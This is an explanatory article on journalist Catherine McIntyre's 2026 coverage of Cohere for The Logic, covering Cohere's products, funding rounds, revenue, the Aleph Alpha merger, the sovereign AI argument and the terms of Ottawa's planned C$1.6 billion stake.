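# Catherine McIntyre's reporting on Cohere: funding, government ties and strategy

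## Catherine McIntyre, The Logic and Cohere

Catherine McIntyre is a Canadian journalist who covers artificial intelligence for The Logic, a subscription business and technology news outlet. In October and November 2026, she reported on Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments, as it sought to raise up to C$7 billion and the federal government agreed to buy a stake in it. Her colleague Murad Hemmadi wrote much of The Logic's earlier coverage of the company.

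### Career and beat

McIntyre came to AI from business reporting. Her author page at The Logic, *Catherine McIntyre*, lists earlier work for the magazines Maclean's and Canadian Business. The National Magazine Awards named her Best New Writer in 2014 for an investigation into cancer clusters in New Brunswick industrial towns. In 2020, the Canadian chapter of the Society of American Business Editors and Writers gave her a Best in Business Award for breaking news about Sidewalk Labs, the Google sister company that wanted to build a high-tech district on Toronto's waterfront. Like her Cohere story, it centred on an agreement between a technology company and a public body.

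An earlier version of The Logic's *Catherine McIntyre* page lists her subjects as venture capital and startups, Canada's institutional investors, and labour issues in the innovation economy. The later version lists her subject as artificial intelligence and describes venture capital, startups and institutional investors as past subjects. Neither version is dated, so they show the order of the two beats but not when she switched.

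Her earlier reporting prepared her for the Cohere story better than her job title suggests. In July 2024 she covered a US$900 million raise by Clio, a British Columbia software firm. That month she also covered the federal ethics commissioner's finding that a former chair of SDTC, Ottawa's clean-technology fund, had broken the Conflict of Interest Act. In January 2025 she wrote about BlackRock quitting a climate finance alliance led by Mark Carney. Carney is now prime minister, and his government is buying into Cohere.

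### The Logic

The Logic sells individual and group subscriptions, licenses its articles, and carries advertising and sponsored pieces, which it labels as paid promotional content. A subscriber can give away up to five full articles a month, and recipients must give an email address to read them. Members of The Logic Council, its membership club, also get a Slack channel, reader surveys and events with the journalists. The Logic promises "100% human-crafted journalism" in its site's footer.

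The Logic advertises that its readers include people at the Government of Canada and at CPP Investments, which invests the national pension plan's money. The government has agreed to invest in Cohere, and CPP Investments already has, according to a February 2026 headline on The Logic's *Murad Hemmadi* page.

News stories on the site carry a "Talking Points" box that summarizes the story in one or two bullet points. Briefings are much shorter. They open with a few sentences of news, name the outlets it came from, and then give background in a paragraph marked "Talking point". *Toronto AI startup Cohere raises US$125M Series B led by Tiger Global* (Hemmadi, 2022) is a typical briefing, about one of the company's early funding rounds (sales of new shares to investors, which companies letter in order). The news part lists the investors. The talking point adds that Cohere's previous round raised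 US$40 million, that it had 60 employees, and that firms in the same field had raised more than US$3 billion in nine months.

### Her Cohere stories

Five stories on the company carry McIntyre's byline, all within about five weeks:

- 15 October 2026: Cohere signs a letter of intent to buy Aisle, a startup that uses AI to find security flaws in software, as reported by McIntyre (2026), in *Cohere plans to acquire cyber startup Aisle*. The purchase had gone through by 13 November, according to Nichols (2026), in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, on the news site BetaKit.
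- 29 October: the Series E round, with up to C$1.6 billion from Ottawa, in McIntyre (2026), in *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake*.
- 2 November: opposition MPs demand the terms of that investment, the subject of McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*.
- 10 November: a briefing on the Paris Call, an AI safety pledge that Canada and Cohere signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.
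- 20 November: a parliamentary committee questions Patrick Pichette, head of a new federal technology agency and a former Cohere director, in McIntyre (2026), in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*.

No Cohere story under McIntyre's name from before 15 October 2026 has surfaced. Hemmadi covered the early funding rounds. He reported on the 2022 round, on talks with investors in *Cohere in talks to raise funding at valuation over US$6B* (Hemmadi, 2023), and on the next completed round in *Cohere raises US$270M Series C led by Inovia* (Hemmadi, 2023). It is less certain who covered the round Cohere announced in July 2024. McIntyre was covering other startups' fundraising at the time and could easily have written about it, but The Logic lists ten pieces by her between 12 and 24 July, including one on Clio's raise, and none is about Cohere.

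Two of McIntyre's other AI stories are relevant to Cohere without being about it. In 2026 she and Hemmadi reported that Canada's new AI strategy included a C$500 million fund to back key firms; The Logic later placed that story alongside her piece on the Conservative challenge. She had therefore covered the federal plan to put public money into chosen AI companies before Ottawa's Cohere investment became public. On 11 November she had an exclusive on Tenstorrent, a chip designer that was competing with Cohere for federal attention by lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts.

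McIntyre also covers subjects other than Cohere. In the first twelve days of November, her byline appeared on stories about a former Ciena employee's claim that the company fired her for reporting a sexual assault, stagnant venture funding in Canada, and the turmoil at Nvidia, the American chipmaker and Cohere investor.

### How she and Hemmadi divide the work

The split looks more like a handover than a division by subject. The Logic describes Hemmadi as covering artificial intelligence, semiconductors, quantum computing and other deep technologies, and he was previously its Ottawa correspondent. Through most of 2026 he wrote Cohere stories of every kind, including those on the company's revenue figures in February, its purchase of the Montreal firm Reliant AI, its contract with the federal innovation department, and its September agreement to combine with the German company Aleph Alpha.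 He also wrote the September story on Pichette's appointment. His last piece on the company before McIntyre's run began was *Cohere opens up its AI platform to give businesses more control* (Hemmadi, 2026), published on 5 October. Ten days later McIntyre reported the Aisle story, and she has covered the federal investment since.

The Logic does not seem to have announced any such arrangement, and the dates are the only evidence for it. McIntyre is also not the only reporter covering Cohere. On 10 November a third reporter, Anita Balakrishnan, covered a new firm that former Cohere engineers had helped to start.

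McIntyre's stories therefore rely on Hemmadi's. When she mentions the Aleph Alpha merger or the Reliant AI purchase, she links to his reporting. A reader who wants to know how Cohere reached its position as of October 2026 will find most of that history in his stories.

### How she reports

McIntyre works largely from documents and named people, and the mix changes as the story moves from the company to Parliament.

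The first two stories begin with announcements. For the Aisle deal, McIntyre used a release from each company and noted that Cohere had not given the price. The government published the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) at 11:03 a.m. on 29 October, and The Logic published her story about an hour later. The story draws on Carney's announcement in Montreal and Cohere's press release, quotes no critic, and ends with a promise of updates. The Logic later changed the headline to lead with Ottawa's money. A story written that quickly is a reliable record of what the parties announced that morning but can't include much else.

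Four days later, in a 2 November story, McIntyre reported on what the announcement had left out. She interviewed the Conservative MP Adam Chambers, who called the money good news for Cohere but asked why the government had to be a shareholder. She also quoted a written statement by Leslyn Lewis, the party's critic for AI and digital government. The story's most useful finding is that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, the federally owned company that negotiated the deal for Ottawa, declined to disclose the terms. Its refusal is better evidence than an opposition complaint that the terms exist and that the negotiator is withholding them.

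McIntyre based her Pichette story on his testimony to the House of Commons government operations and estimates committee on 19 November. She compared it with his submission to the government's AI strategy task force a year earlier, in which he had urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion. The article links to the submission, so readers can check the wording. His statements about his current dealings with the company are harder to check, and she attributes them to him throughout.

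McIntyre offers few judgments of her own, and they are mild. In the Aisle story, she writes that the run of acquisitions could help Cohere catch up with its competitors "in some respects". Elsewhere she reports the company's claims without endorsing them, writing that Cohere "markets itself as" a sovereign AI provider and "has positioned itself as" an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. She appears to have published no signed opinion on the risks of AI.

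### What Cohere makes

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. All three had studied computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. Hemmadi describes them as former researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. Gomez is chief executive and Zhang is chief technology officer. The company launched publicly in May 2021.

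Cohere's best-known models are the Command series, large language models that learn from huge quantities of text to write, summarise and answer questions. The company also sells narrower models that support them. Embed represents the meaning of a text as numbers so that a computer can search by meaning, Rerank sorts search results by relevance, and others transcribe speech or extract text from documents.

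North, the company's other main product, is a platform for running AI agents, programs that carry out a task over several steps instead of answering a single question. Hemmadi calls it an agent harness, software that connects a model to tools, memory and data and enforces the rules its users set. An employee might have an agent gather figures from several internal systems and draft a report. Cohere unveiled North in January 2025 with the bank RBC as its first big customer and released it widely that August. Bell, the Saudi telecom company STC, the Aston Martin Formula One team and the federal innovation department also use it. The October 2026 version, North 2, lets an employer cap what each team spends on AI and use models from Cohere's rivals.

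Cohere's pitch differs from that of a consumer chatbot in where the software runs. The company offers private deployment, either "on-prem", on computers in the customer's own building, or in a virtual private cloud, an isolated section of a cloud company's data centre. In both cases, Cohere does not receive the customer's data. Private deployment is central in practice to what the company and the government call sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier for data storage, computing or access.

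### A ministry with its own servers

If a ministry uses a model through an ordinary online service to summarise citizens' appeals against benefit decisions, it sends each appeal to computers run by the developer or its cloud provider, perhaps in another country. The supplier can change the model overnight, raise the price or close the account.

With private deployment, the ministry receives a copy of the model and the software to run it, and installs both on machines in its own building that have the specialised chips large models need. Requests from officials travel only between their desks and those machines. The ministry decides who may log in, which files the model can read, how long to keep usage records, and when to install a new version. It can also disconnect the machines from the internet. If a foreign government ordered companies under its authority to stop serving Canada, the ministry's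 copy would keep working, provided neither the licence nor the software required outside contact.

The ministry still depends heavily on others. Cohere chose the training data and decided how the model should behave, and the ministry cannot see or revisit those choices just by running a copy. It cannot easily train a replacement either. Gomez told Hemmadi in 2023 that training such models is "extraordinarily expensive". The ministry owns its chips, but they probably come from Nvidia, so it must go back to an American supplier for more. Someone also has to supply security fixes, which must be carried in by hand if the system is disconnected.

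If the ministry chose the private cloud instead of its own building, it would also depend on the cloud operator. If it used North 2 to connect to a rival's model hosted on the rival's computers, the appeals would leave the ministry.

A model that nobody updates soon falls behind, and whoever owns Cohere decides what it develops next, where it does the work and on what terms it sells the result. A private deployment contract can protect the ministry's files without giving the ministry any say in those decisions. In the statement McIntyre quoted, Lewis asked what would happen if someone bought Cohere, a risk that remains even if the model runs on servers in a government building.

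## Cohere's money and strategy up to September 2026

Cohere raised about US$1.5 billion from investors between February 2022 and September 2025. Hemmadi covered most of the funding rounds for The Logic, including the 2024 round in *Cohere raises US$500M Series D* (Hemmadi, 2024) and the August 2025 round in *Cohere raises US$500M at US$6.8B valuation* (Hemmadi, 2025). The September 2025 figures come from Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

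| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 (Series B) | US$125 million | Tiger Global | not given | Hemmadi |
| June 2023 (Series C) | US$270 million | Inovia Capital | not given | Hemmadi |
| July 2024 (Series D) | US$500 million | PSP Investments | US$5.5 billion | Hemmadi |
| August 2025 | US$500 million | Radical Ventures, Inovia Capital | US$6.8 billion | Hemmadi |
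| September 2025 (addition to the August round) | US$100 million | same round; the new money came from the Business Development Bank of Canada and Nexxus Capital Management | about US$7 billion | Bloomberg |

Tiger Global is a New York fund, but the later lead investors are Canadian. Inovia is in Montreal, Radical is in Toronto, and PSP invests the pensions of federal public servants. Export Development Canada and the Business Development Bank, two other federal Crown corporations, invested in 2024 and 2025 respectively. Federal institutions were therefore backing Cohere well before the government announced its stake.

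Cohere's valuation rose slowly by the standards of the field. In 2023, Hemmadi reported funding talks at a valuation of more than US$6 billion, but the 2024 round valued the company at US$5.5 billion, and a year later it was valued at US$6.8 billion. By then, Hemmadi noted, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, two startups led by former OpenAI executives, had raised more than Cohere at higher valuations without launching a product.

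### Small models for business customers

Cohere said it could get by on less money because it needed less. Hemmadi (2025) described the strategy in a February 2025 feature, *Cohere has a plan to win the AI race*, mainly through an interview with Frosst. The big American labs were relying on scaling laws, the observation that a model keeps improving as its developer trains it on more data with more compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on). Frosst said that this was not really true, and that Cohere had done well by training smaller models with less compute on better data.

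The strategy also suited Cohere because it could not have outspent its rivals. It had raised about US$1 billion by then, compared with nearly US$15.8 billion for Anthropic and US$23.9 billion for OpenAI, according to figures Hemmadi took from the data firm PitchBook.

Small models have a practical advantage for the customers Cohere wants. Command A, which Cohere launched in March 2025, ran on two Nvidia chips where competitors needed dozens, according to Decoder.ca's *Cohere* (2025), a page of short news summaries. A bank that keeps a model in its own building has to buy the chips, so needing only two makes private deployment much cheaper.

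Cohere sold only to businesses and governments, and it started with a few large ones. It was developing a banking version of North, its agent platform, with RBC, and planned to sell that version to other banks later. It was doing the same for telecoms with STC. Frosst's argument for North was that answering office questions often requires data from several systems. For example, a manager might ask how long the person who handles the company's largest account has worked there. An assistant built into the sales software could identify the account and the person, but not the start date, which is in the human resources system.

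The company also saw an opening in languages that American developers had neglected. It had built a Japanese model, Takane, with Fujitsu, and wanted similar partners for Arabic, French and Korean.

Frosst dismissed much of what excited the rest of the industry. He said Cohere would not build an image generator because businesses did not need "more pictures of cats". He considered pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, more or less a distraction, and later that year gave his mantra as "ROI, not AGI". He also called reasoning, the ability of newer models to work through a problem before answering, that year's buzzword. His judgment about reasoning has not held up, since it has become standard in the leading labs' models.

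Hemmadi (2026) pointed out in *Cohere's Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage* that by April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had successful versions of ChatGPT and Claude for companies. That same month, Goldman (2026) wrote in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, published in Fortune, that Cohere "has struggled to keep pace" with the American leaders. Joelle Pineau, who left Meta to become Cohere's chief AI officer, told Hemmadi that "Cohere made the right bet before it was the right bet". She said companies that sell to businesses grow more slowly because business customers are harder to sign up than the general public.

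### Revenue

Cohere's published revenue figures come mostly from press reports and outside estimates. They usually give an annualised rate, which projects recent monthly sales over a full year, so they exceed actual sales when a company is growing.

In August 2025 Hemmadi cited a reported annual revenue rate of US$100 million, up from US$35 million in March 2024, and a target of US$200 million by the end of the year. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR*, an analyst's estimate, puts the rate at US$22 million in March 2024 and US$150 million in October 2025. In February 2026 CNBC reported US$240 million for 2025, which would mean Cohere beat its target.

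Hemmadi (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*, treated the US$240 million as an annual rate of recurring revenue that Cohere reached during 2025. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, described it as the year's revenue. If Sacra's October estimate is roughly right, Cohere cannot have sold US$240 million of AI in all of 2025, so Hemmadi's reading is more plausible. Deutscher was still using the figure in mid-September 2026, and no newer one has appeared.

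OpenAI's annualised revenue was about US$50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's December 2026 article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. That is roughly 200 times Cohere's rate, but Cohere's figure is almost a year older and its revenue has probably grown since. Sacra's figures for July 2025 are closer in time to Cohere's, and put OpenAI at US$13 billion and Anthropic at US$5 billion, about 87 and 33 times Cohere's rate three months later.

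Investors nevertheless paid more for each dollar of Cohere's revenue than for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Sacra calculates that the US$7 billion valuation was 46.7 times Cohere's annualized revenue, against 38.5 for OpenAI and 36.6 for Anthropic. At that price, investors were counting on fast growth from a small base. Patrick Pichette, then an Inovia partner joining Cohere's board, told Hemmadi that the company was "making money on every contract", contrasting it with firms "burning gazillions of dollars". He had just invested in Cohere, and a company can profit on each contract and still lose money after paying for research and training.

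### Federal money before the stake

Ottawa made its first large commitment to Cohere in December 2024, when it offered up to C$240 million towards computing power, and finalised the award in March 2025. The award was the first from the AI Compute Challenge, a C$700 million fund for data centres within the C$2 billion Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. The strategy also includes a C$300 million AI Compute Access Fund, according to Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure*.

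Accounts differ on what the C$240 million was for. In the Walrus magazine article *Cohere Is Canada's Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?*, Sobowale (2025) describes it as support for building a C$725 million data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Decoder.ca puts Cohere's computing project at C$725 million and describes the data centre as a multibillion-dollar one. Hemmadi wrote that the grant would help pay for processing power that Cohere planned to buy at the data centre.

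The last two accounts fit together. CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out computing power, would build the data centre and fill it with Nvidia chips. Cohere would be the main tenant and buy computing from CoreWeave, with the government paying up to a third of the C$725 million. On that reading, Canada was subsidising a customer of the data centre, and much of the subsidy would end up with the American company that built it.

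Geoff Gordon, who runs Denvr Dataworks, a cloud provider in Calgary, told Hemmadi that this was "just ridiculous". He said Cohere could spend its own money as it liked, but Ottawa should have made using a Canadian supplier a condition of the subsidy. Gordon's firm competes for that kind of business, but his account of where the money would go looks right. Frosst replied that Cohere had chosen CoreWeave through a competitive process to get "the best compute possible", and that he hoped Canadian firms would offer comparable infrastructure "one day". He added that Cohere had not trained its models in Canada before because the country lacked the capacity.

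On 19 August 2025, two ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to explore uses of its AI across the public service and ways to build up Canada's AI exports (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported the same day that the memorandum was non-binding and that the government had committed no money. A spokesperson for Evan Solomon, the AI minister, mentioned only discussions about possible future testing.

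Some federal bodies were already customers. The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, had contracted for Cohere's services, and the innovation department had built one of the company's models into a tool that summarises parliamentary committee meetings. Gomez, the chief executive, told Hemmadi in July 2025 that the public sector was "not a huge piece of our business at present".

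That began to change in 2026, when the innovation department signed what Hemmadi called Cohere's first significant federal contract. The company was also trying to sell to the Canadian Armed Forces. By spring 2026, Ottawa was subsidising Cohere's computing, buying its software and investing in it through Crown corporations.

### The Aleph Alpha merger

On 24 April 2026, Cohere announced that it would merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company also founded in 2019. Aleph Alpha had once been Germany's main hope for a home-grown large language model. In late 2023 it announced more than US$500 million in funding from backers including Schwarz Group, the retail conglomerate that owns the Lidl supermarkets. That sum included research, business and licensing commitments, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. This may be why Deutscher counts only about US$126 million in venture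 funding. In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build ever-larger models and turned to software that helps clients build their own AI applications.

Hemmadi, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Cohere's shareholders would get 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's would get 10 per cent. In September, Riehl (2026) recalled in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the companies had called the deal a merger, but that a source had told BetaKit Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha.

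The Financial Times reported a value of about US$20 billion for the combined company. Based on the split reported by Handelsblatt, Cohere's share would be worth about US$18 billion, more than two and a half times its valuation seven months earlier. This is a rough estimate because both reports are unconfirmed, but Aleph Alpha's 10 per cent share cannot account for most of the increase. The rest would have to come from investors' hopes for the combined business or from money they expected to invest.

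Some of that money was to come from Schwarz Group, which committed US$600 million and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round, the Series E. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes this commitment, €500 million, as "structured financing", which usually means something more complicated than buying shares. Schwarz would also be a supplier, since Cohere planned to sell its sovereign AI service through Stackit, the group's cloud business.

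Pineau told Hemmadi that Aleph Alpha's main attraction was its people. Cohere could have sold to German customers from Canada, but it needed local engineers to adapt the software. Aleph Alpha had them, along with customers that included the German military. Pineau said it was too early to tell whether Cohere would keep Aleph Alpha's technology, and that the two firms would spend the next few months "digging down into the code". As a further inducement, the German government planned to act as an anchor customer and to favour sovereign AI in public purchasing, according to The Decoder.

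The companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September 2026. The combined firm would have more than 1,000 employees, with two Aleph Alpha executives, Ilhan Scheer and Samuel Weinbach, as chief operating officer and chief research officer respectively. Hemmadi had reported in April that the company would have its headquarters in Canada, but in September Cohere announced plans for two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin.

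The deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to close it before the end of the year. On 30 September, Hemmadi (2026) wrote in *Cohere's new backer Schwarz Digits is exploring compute capacity in Canada* that Schwarz would lead the Series E once the merger was complete. Schwarz led the round's first close on 29 October, but by early December there was still no report that the merger had closed. Either the companies completed the merger quietly, or Schwarz went ahead with the round before it was complete.

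### The case for sovereign AI

Cohere's 2025 sales pitch was mostly about privacy and cost, but by the time of the merger, national borders had become central to it. In February 2025, when Hemmadi asked Frosst about American plans to dominate AI, he answered that science and technology "exist beyond national borders".

Pineau told Hemmadi that governments wanted sovereign AI to keep as much of the technology as possible in domestic hands, while companies wanted to be sure that nobody would cut them off from systems they depend on. Solomon said that Cohere could help customers caught between "either a hyperscaler or hegemon", meaning the American cloud giants or China. Pichette thought the deal might produce infrastructure from outside the US and China that would last for fifty years. All three had reasons to promote the deal. Goldman cites a more detached version of the argument from Anton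 Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Leicht argues that countries other than the US and China must find a niche in the AI economy while relying on others for computing power and for the best defences against AI-powered threats.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. This supported Cohere's case for sovereign AI much better than any of the earlier examples. *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* (Soltys, 2026) includes a podcast interview, recorded before the order, in which Frosst said that if all your technology comes from one country and that country sometimes shuts off access, "that's not a foundation you can build on". After the order, Cohere said it had received a "huge number" of enquiries.

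The order showed that foreign customers could suddenly lose access, which until then they could have treated as a remote possibility. It is weaker evidence for Cohere's business, because enquiries may not lead to sales. Cohere could have offered a customer that lost Fable 5 a model that no American official could switch off, but that model would probably have been less capable.

A critic quoted in Research Money's *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* said that companies seeking government contracts and subsidies had fuelled the debate over sovereign AI by lobbying. The critic also said that federal funding was too small to build large-scale infrastructure.

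### How Canadian is Cohere?

Sobowale objects in The Walrus that Cohere, which Ottawa is counting on for independence from the US, itself depends heavily on American technology. The main example is the CoreWeave data centre. Sobowale names two possible Canadian suppliers, ThinkOn and Cerio, but concedes that neither uses the same technology as CoreWeave, which has access to Nvidia's chips. The other example is Palantir, the American data company that works for US military, intelligence and immigration agencies. At a 2024 conference, a Cohere representative described building custom models for Palantir's customers without naming the customers.

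Cohere has other ties to the United States. Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce all invested in 2023, and the chipmaker AMD was a shareholder by 2025. Sacra estimates that American customers still provided about 55 per cent of revenue in 2025, down from about 85 per cent less than a year before. On 25 March 2025, four days after Ottawa finalised the C$240 million, Cohere's head of global public sector, Dave Ferris, testified in Washington to a US Senate armed services subcommittee. Ferris (2025) mentioned his years on the Joint Staff at the Pentagon.

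Cohere has responded differently to criticism over Palantir, its suppliers and its ownership. Frosst told Hemmadi that he was unfamiliar with the Palantir work but comfortable with any customer that followed Cohere's terms of use, which prohibit using its products to create or operate weapons. The company defended its choice of suppliers by saying it had bought the best computing available. In 2025, Gomez stressed that Cohere was "Canadian-headquartered" and urged Canadian founders to resist selling to American buyers. When Cohere announced the merger, it said it would remain Canadian-owned.

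Those replies address who controls Cohere better than they address what it depends on. BetaKit's opinion piece *What Canada's AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* argues that policy should consider who controls a technology instead of where it is located. By that test, an American company's data centre in Ontario is a poor guarantee of sovereignty. If Washington ordered CoreWeave to stop serving Cohere, Cohere would have to find somewhere else to train its next models.

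In 2025 Cohere made Bell its preferred provider of AI infrastructure in Canada. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Schwarz Group, told Hemmadi in September 2026 that it was considering adding computing capacity there, perhaps through partnerships with telecom companies. Either company could reduce Cohere's reliance on American data centres, though probably not on American chips.

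## The federal stake in Cohere, October and November 2026

A month after agreeing terms with Aleph Alpha, Cohere announced another European purchase, the subject of McIntyre's first story on the company.

### The Aisle acquisition

On 15 October 2026, Cohere said it had signed a letter of intent to buy the cybersecurity startup Aisle. Such a letter usually comes before a binding contract. Ondrej Vlcek, who used to run the Czech antivirus maker Avast, founded Aisle in 2025 with Stanislav Fort and Jaya Baloo. McIntyre reported that Aisle's AI looks for previously unknown security flaws in software, checks its findings and helps write the fixes.

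Cohere said the deal would strengthen security for customers in regulated industries, including those that run its models on their own machines or on systems cut off from the internet. It also planned to sell security tools separately through a new unit, Cohere Cyber, with Vlcek as senior vice-president. Baloo would become Cohere's chief information security officer. Fort, who had worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would lead research on AI security and work with Zhang, the chief technology officer, to apply that research when training models.

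McIntyre said such deals could help Cohere catch up in some respects, which is fair if she meant security. Aisle brought a product that Cohere lacked and a team of 50, according to BetaKit's report on the Cubic purchase. Fort's research may also improve Cohere's models. But a firm of Aisle's size can do little about Cohere's shortage of money and computing power compared with the big American labs.

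On 13 November, Cohere announced that it had completed the purchase and also bought Cubic, a London startup whose AI reviews programmers' code. It gave no price for either company. Cohere also promised a "substantial long-term investment" in Prague, where Aisle has its headquarters, and said the city would become its global centre for AI cybersecurity.

### The Series E round

By then Cohere had far more money to spend. On 29 October, Cohere (2026) announced the "initial close" of its Series E, with a target of up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. At an initial close, a company signs its first investors and keeps looking for more, so the C$7 billion was still a goal. Cohere called the round the largest private financing ever raised by a Canadian technology company, which will be true only if it raises enough of that target.

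Cohere declined to say how much investors had committed. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it" (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*, The Next Web).

Only two investors' amounts are public. Schwarz Group, which led the round, had committed US$600 million (about C$840 million), and Ottawa agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion. Together they account for about C$2.4 billion, roughly 35 per cent of the target. If "most of it" means more than half and includes Ottawa's full C$1.6 billion, the other investors must have committed at least C$1.1 billion in total.

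The other investors McIntyre listed were Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital, which were new, and Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures, which had invested before. Some of the investors also do business with Cohere. Nvidia makes the chips that Cohere's models run on, Schwarz plans to host its software, and Bell is a customer and a supplier of computing. Part of what they invest may therefore come back to them as sales.

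Cohere's fundraising target had grown since September, when the Globe and Mail reported talks to raise between US$2 billion and US$3 billion at a valuation of US$20 billion. McLauchlan (2026) cited that report in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, published on BetaKit the day Carney announced the federal money. By then Cohere was seeking up to US$5 billion at almost the same valuation. It said it would use the money to develop models and products, secure long-term computing capacity and expand abroad.

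### How much of Cohere C$1.6 billion buys

The government announced how much it would invest in Cohere but not what share it would get. Any estimate of that share depends on whether the C$35.7 billion valuation is pre-money, which excludes the cash raised in the round, or post-money, which includes it.

The C$35.7 billion valuation of Cohere includes the full C$7 billion round. McIntyre's first two stories on the round don't make this clear, but it follows from the US dollar figures. Dina, citing Bloomberg, gives a valuation of US$20.5 billion before the new money and a full round of up to US$5 billion, which add up to US$25.5 billion. Chadwick himself described the US$20.5 billion as pre-money, according to *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press). Bloomberg converted Ottawa's C$1.6 billion to US$1.14 billion, a rate of about C$1.40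 to the US dollar. At that rate, US$25.5 billion is almost exactly C$35.7 billion.

| Assumption | Value of Cohere after the round | Share that C$1.6 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| C$35.7 billion is post-money and Cohere raises the full C$7 billion | C$35.7 billion | 4.5% |
| C$35.7 billion is pre-money and Cohere raises the full C$7 billion | C$42.7 billion | 3.7% |
| C$35.7 billion is post-money for the full round, but Cohere raises only C$3.5 billion | C$32.2 billion | 5.0% |

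The best estimate of the federal stake is therefore about 4.5 per cent, or slightly more if the round raises less than planned. This assumes that Ottawa pays the full C$1.6 billion and buys all its shares at the same price as other investors. However, the government plans to pay in stages and has not said what price per share it will pay in the later ones.

According to the German press, Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to get 10 per cent of the combined company. If the C$35.7 billion left out the shares that Cohere would issue to them, Ottawa's 4.5 per cent would shrink to about 4 per cent once the merger closed. That omission seems unlikely, because the Financial Times had put the combined company at about US$20 billion in April, so US$20.5 billion looks like a price for both firms.

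It is also unclear when Aleph Alpha became part of Cohere. On 2 November, McIntyre wrote that the two had recently merged. On 13 November, Cohere listed Aleph Alpha among the four deals it had "completed" that year, but linked to its announcement that the deal had been signed. BetaKit reported the same day that the merger was still in its final stages.

Cohere's new valuation of C$35.7 billion is about 3.6 times its 2025 valuation. McIntyre gives the 2025 figure in US dollars, as US$7 billion, which is about C$9.8 billion. Comparing her two figures without converting the currency would make the new valuation look five times as high. Up to C$7 billion of the new valuation is the investors' own cash, and excluding the full amount reduces the multiple to 2.9. Also taking off a tenth for Aleph Alpha reduces it to about 2.6.

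Cohere's sales grew at about the same pace. The company said its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, rose by more than 165 per cent in the year to the end of September, to over 2.65 times its earlier level. Series E investors were therefore paying roughly the same price for each dollar of revenue as investors had a year earlier, and that price was already high. Cohere gave the growth rate but not the revenue itself. It also said its number of customers had grown twentyfold to 300. If both growth figures are right, the average new customer spends far less than the early ones did.

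### The conditions

The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement set out what Cohere had promised in return. It must:

- keep its Canadian incorporation and its Canadian headquarters;
- create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030;
- put money into Canadian research partnerships and offer openings to students and new graduates;
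- continue its work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The jobs target is demanding. Cohere had just over 800 employees worldwide in mid-November, before adding Aisle's 50, so it would have to hire more technical staff in Canada than it employed in total. The computing target is also large, at slightly more than the most Ottawa will invest. The money has to go into infrastructure in Canada, but the published wording doesn't require that infrastructure to be Canadian-owned, so another data centre like the one CoreWeave is building in Ontario could count.

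The headquarters condition is the weakest. The phrase "Canadian headquarters" seems to allow Cohere's planned second headquarters in Berlin. An American company could also buy Cohere, leave it incorporated in Canada with an office in Toronto, and still comply with the wording.

Only one means of enforcement is public. Ottawa will invest in stages, and Cohere must report regularly on its progress, including on jobs and investment in Canada. If the company falls behind, the government could presumably hold back the next payment. This works only while payments remain, and the government did not say how many stages there would be or whether the last would come before the 2030 deadlines. It also did not say whether it would make the reports public or could recover money already paid.

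Because the deal was staged, headlines about it were also premature. Three days after the announcement, the CTV News report *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) treated the purchase as done, but the government had announced a commitment to invest and called the investment "planned".

### The argument over public money

McIntyre reported the Conservative objections on 2 November. Adam Chambers, the MP for Simcoe North in Ontario, told her that if the terms were good for investors, they should have attracted enough private money. Canada has very large pension plans and plenty of investors interested in technology, he said, "so what's the gap the government was trying to fill?"

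Carney had said that Ottawa was investing on a "commercial basis", which makes the question harder to answer. If private investors would have paid the same price, Cohere did not need the government. Otherwise, Ottawa is either paying too much or getting something that an ordinary investor would not value. Chambers said he would not judge whether taxpayers had a good deal until he saw the details.

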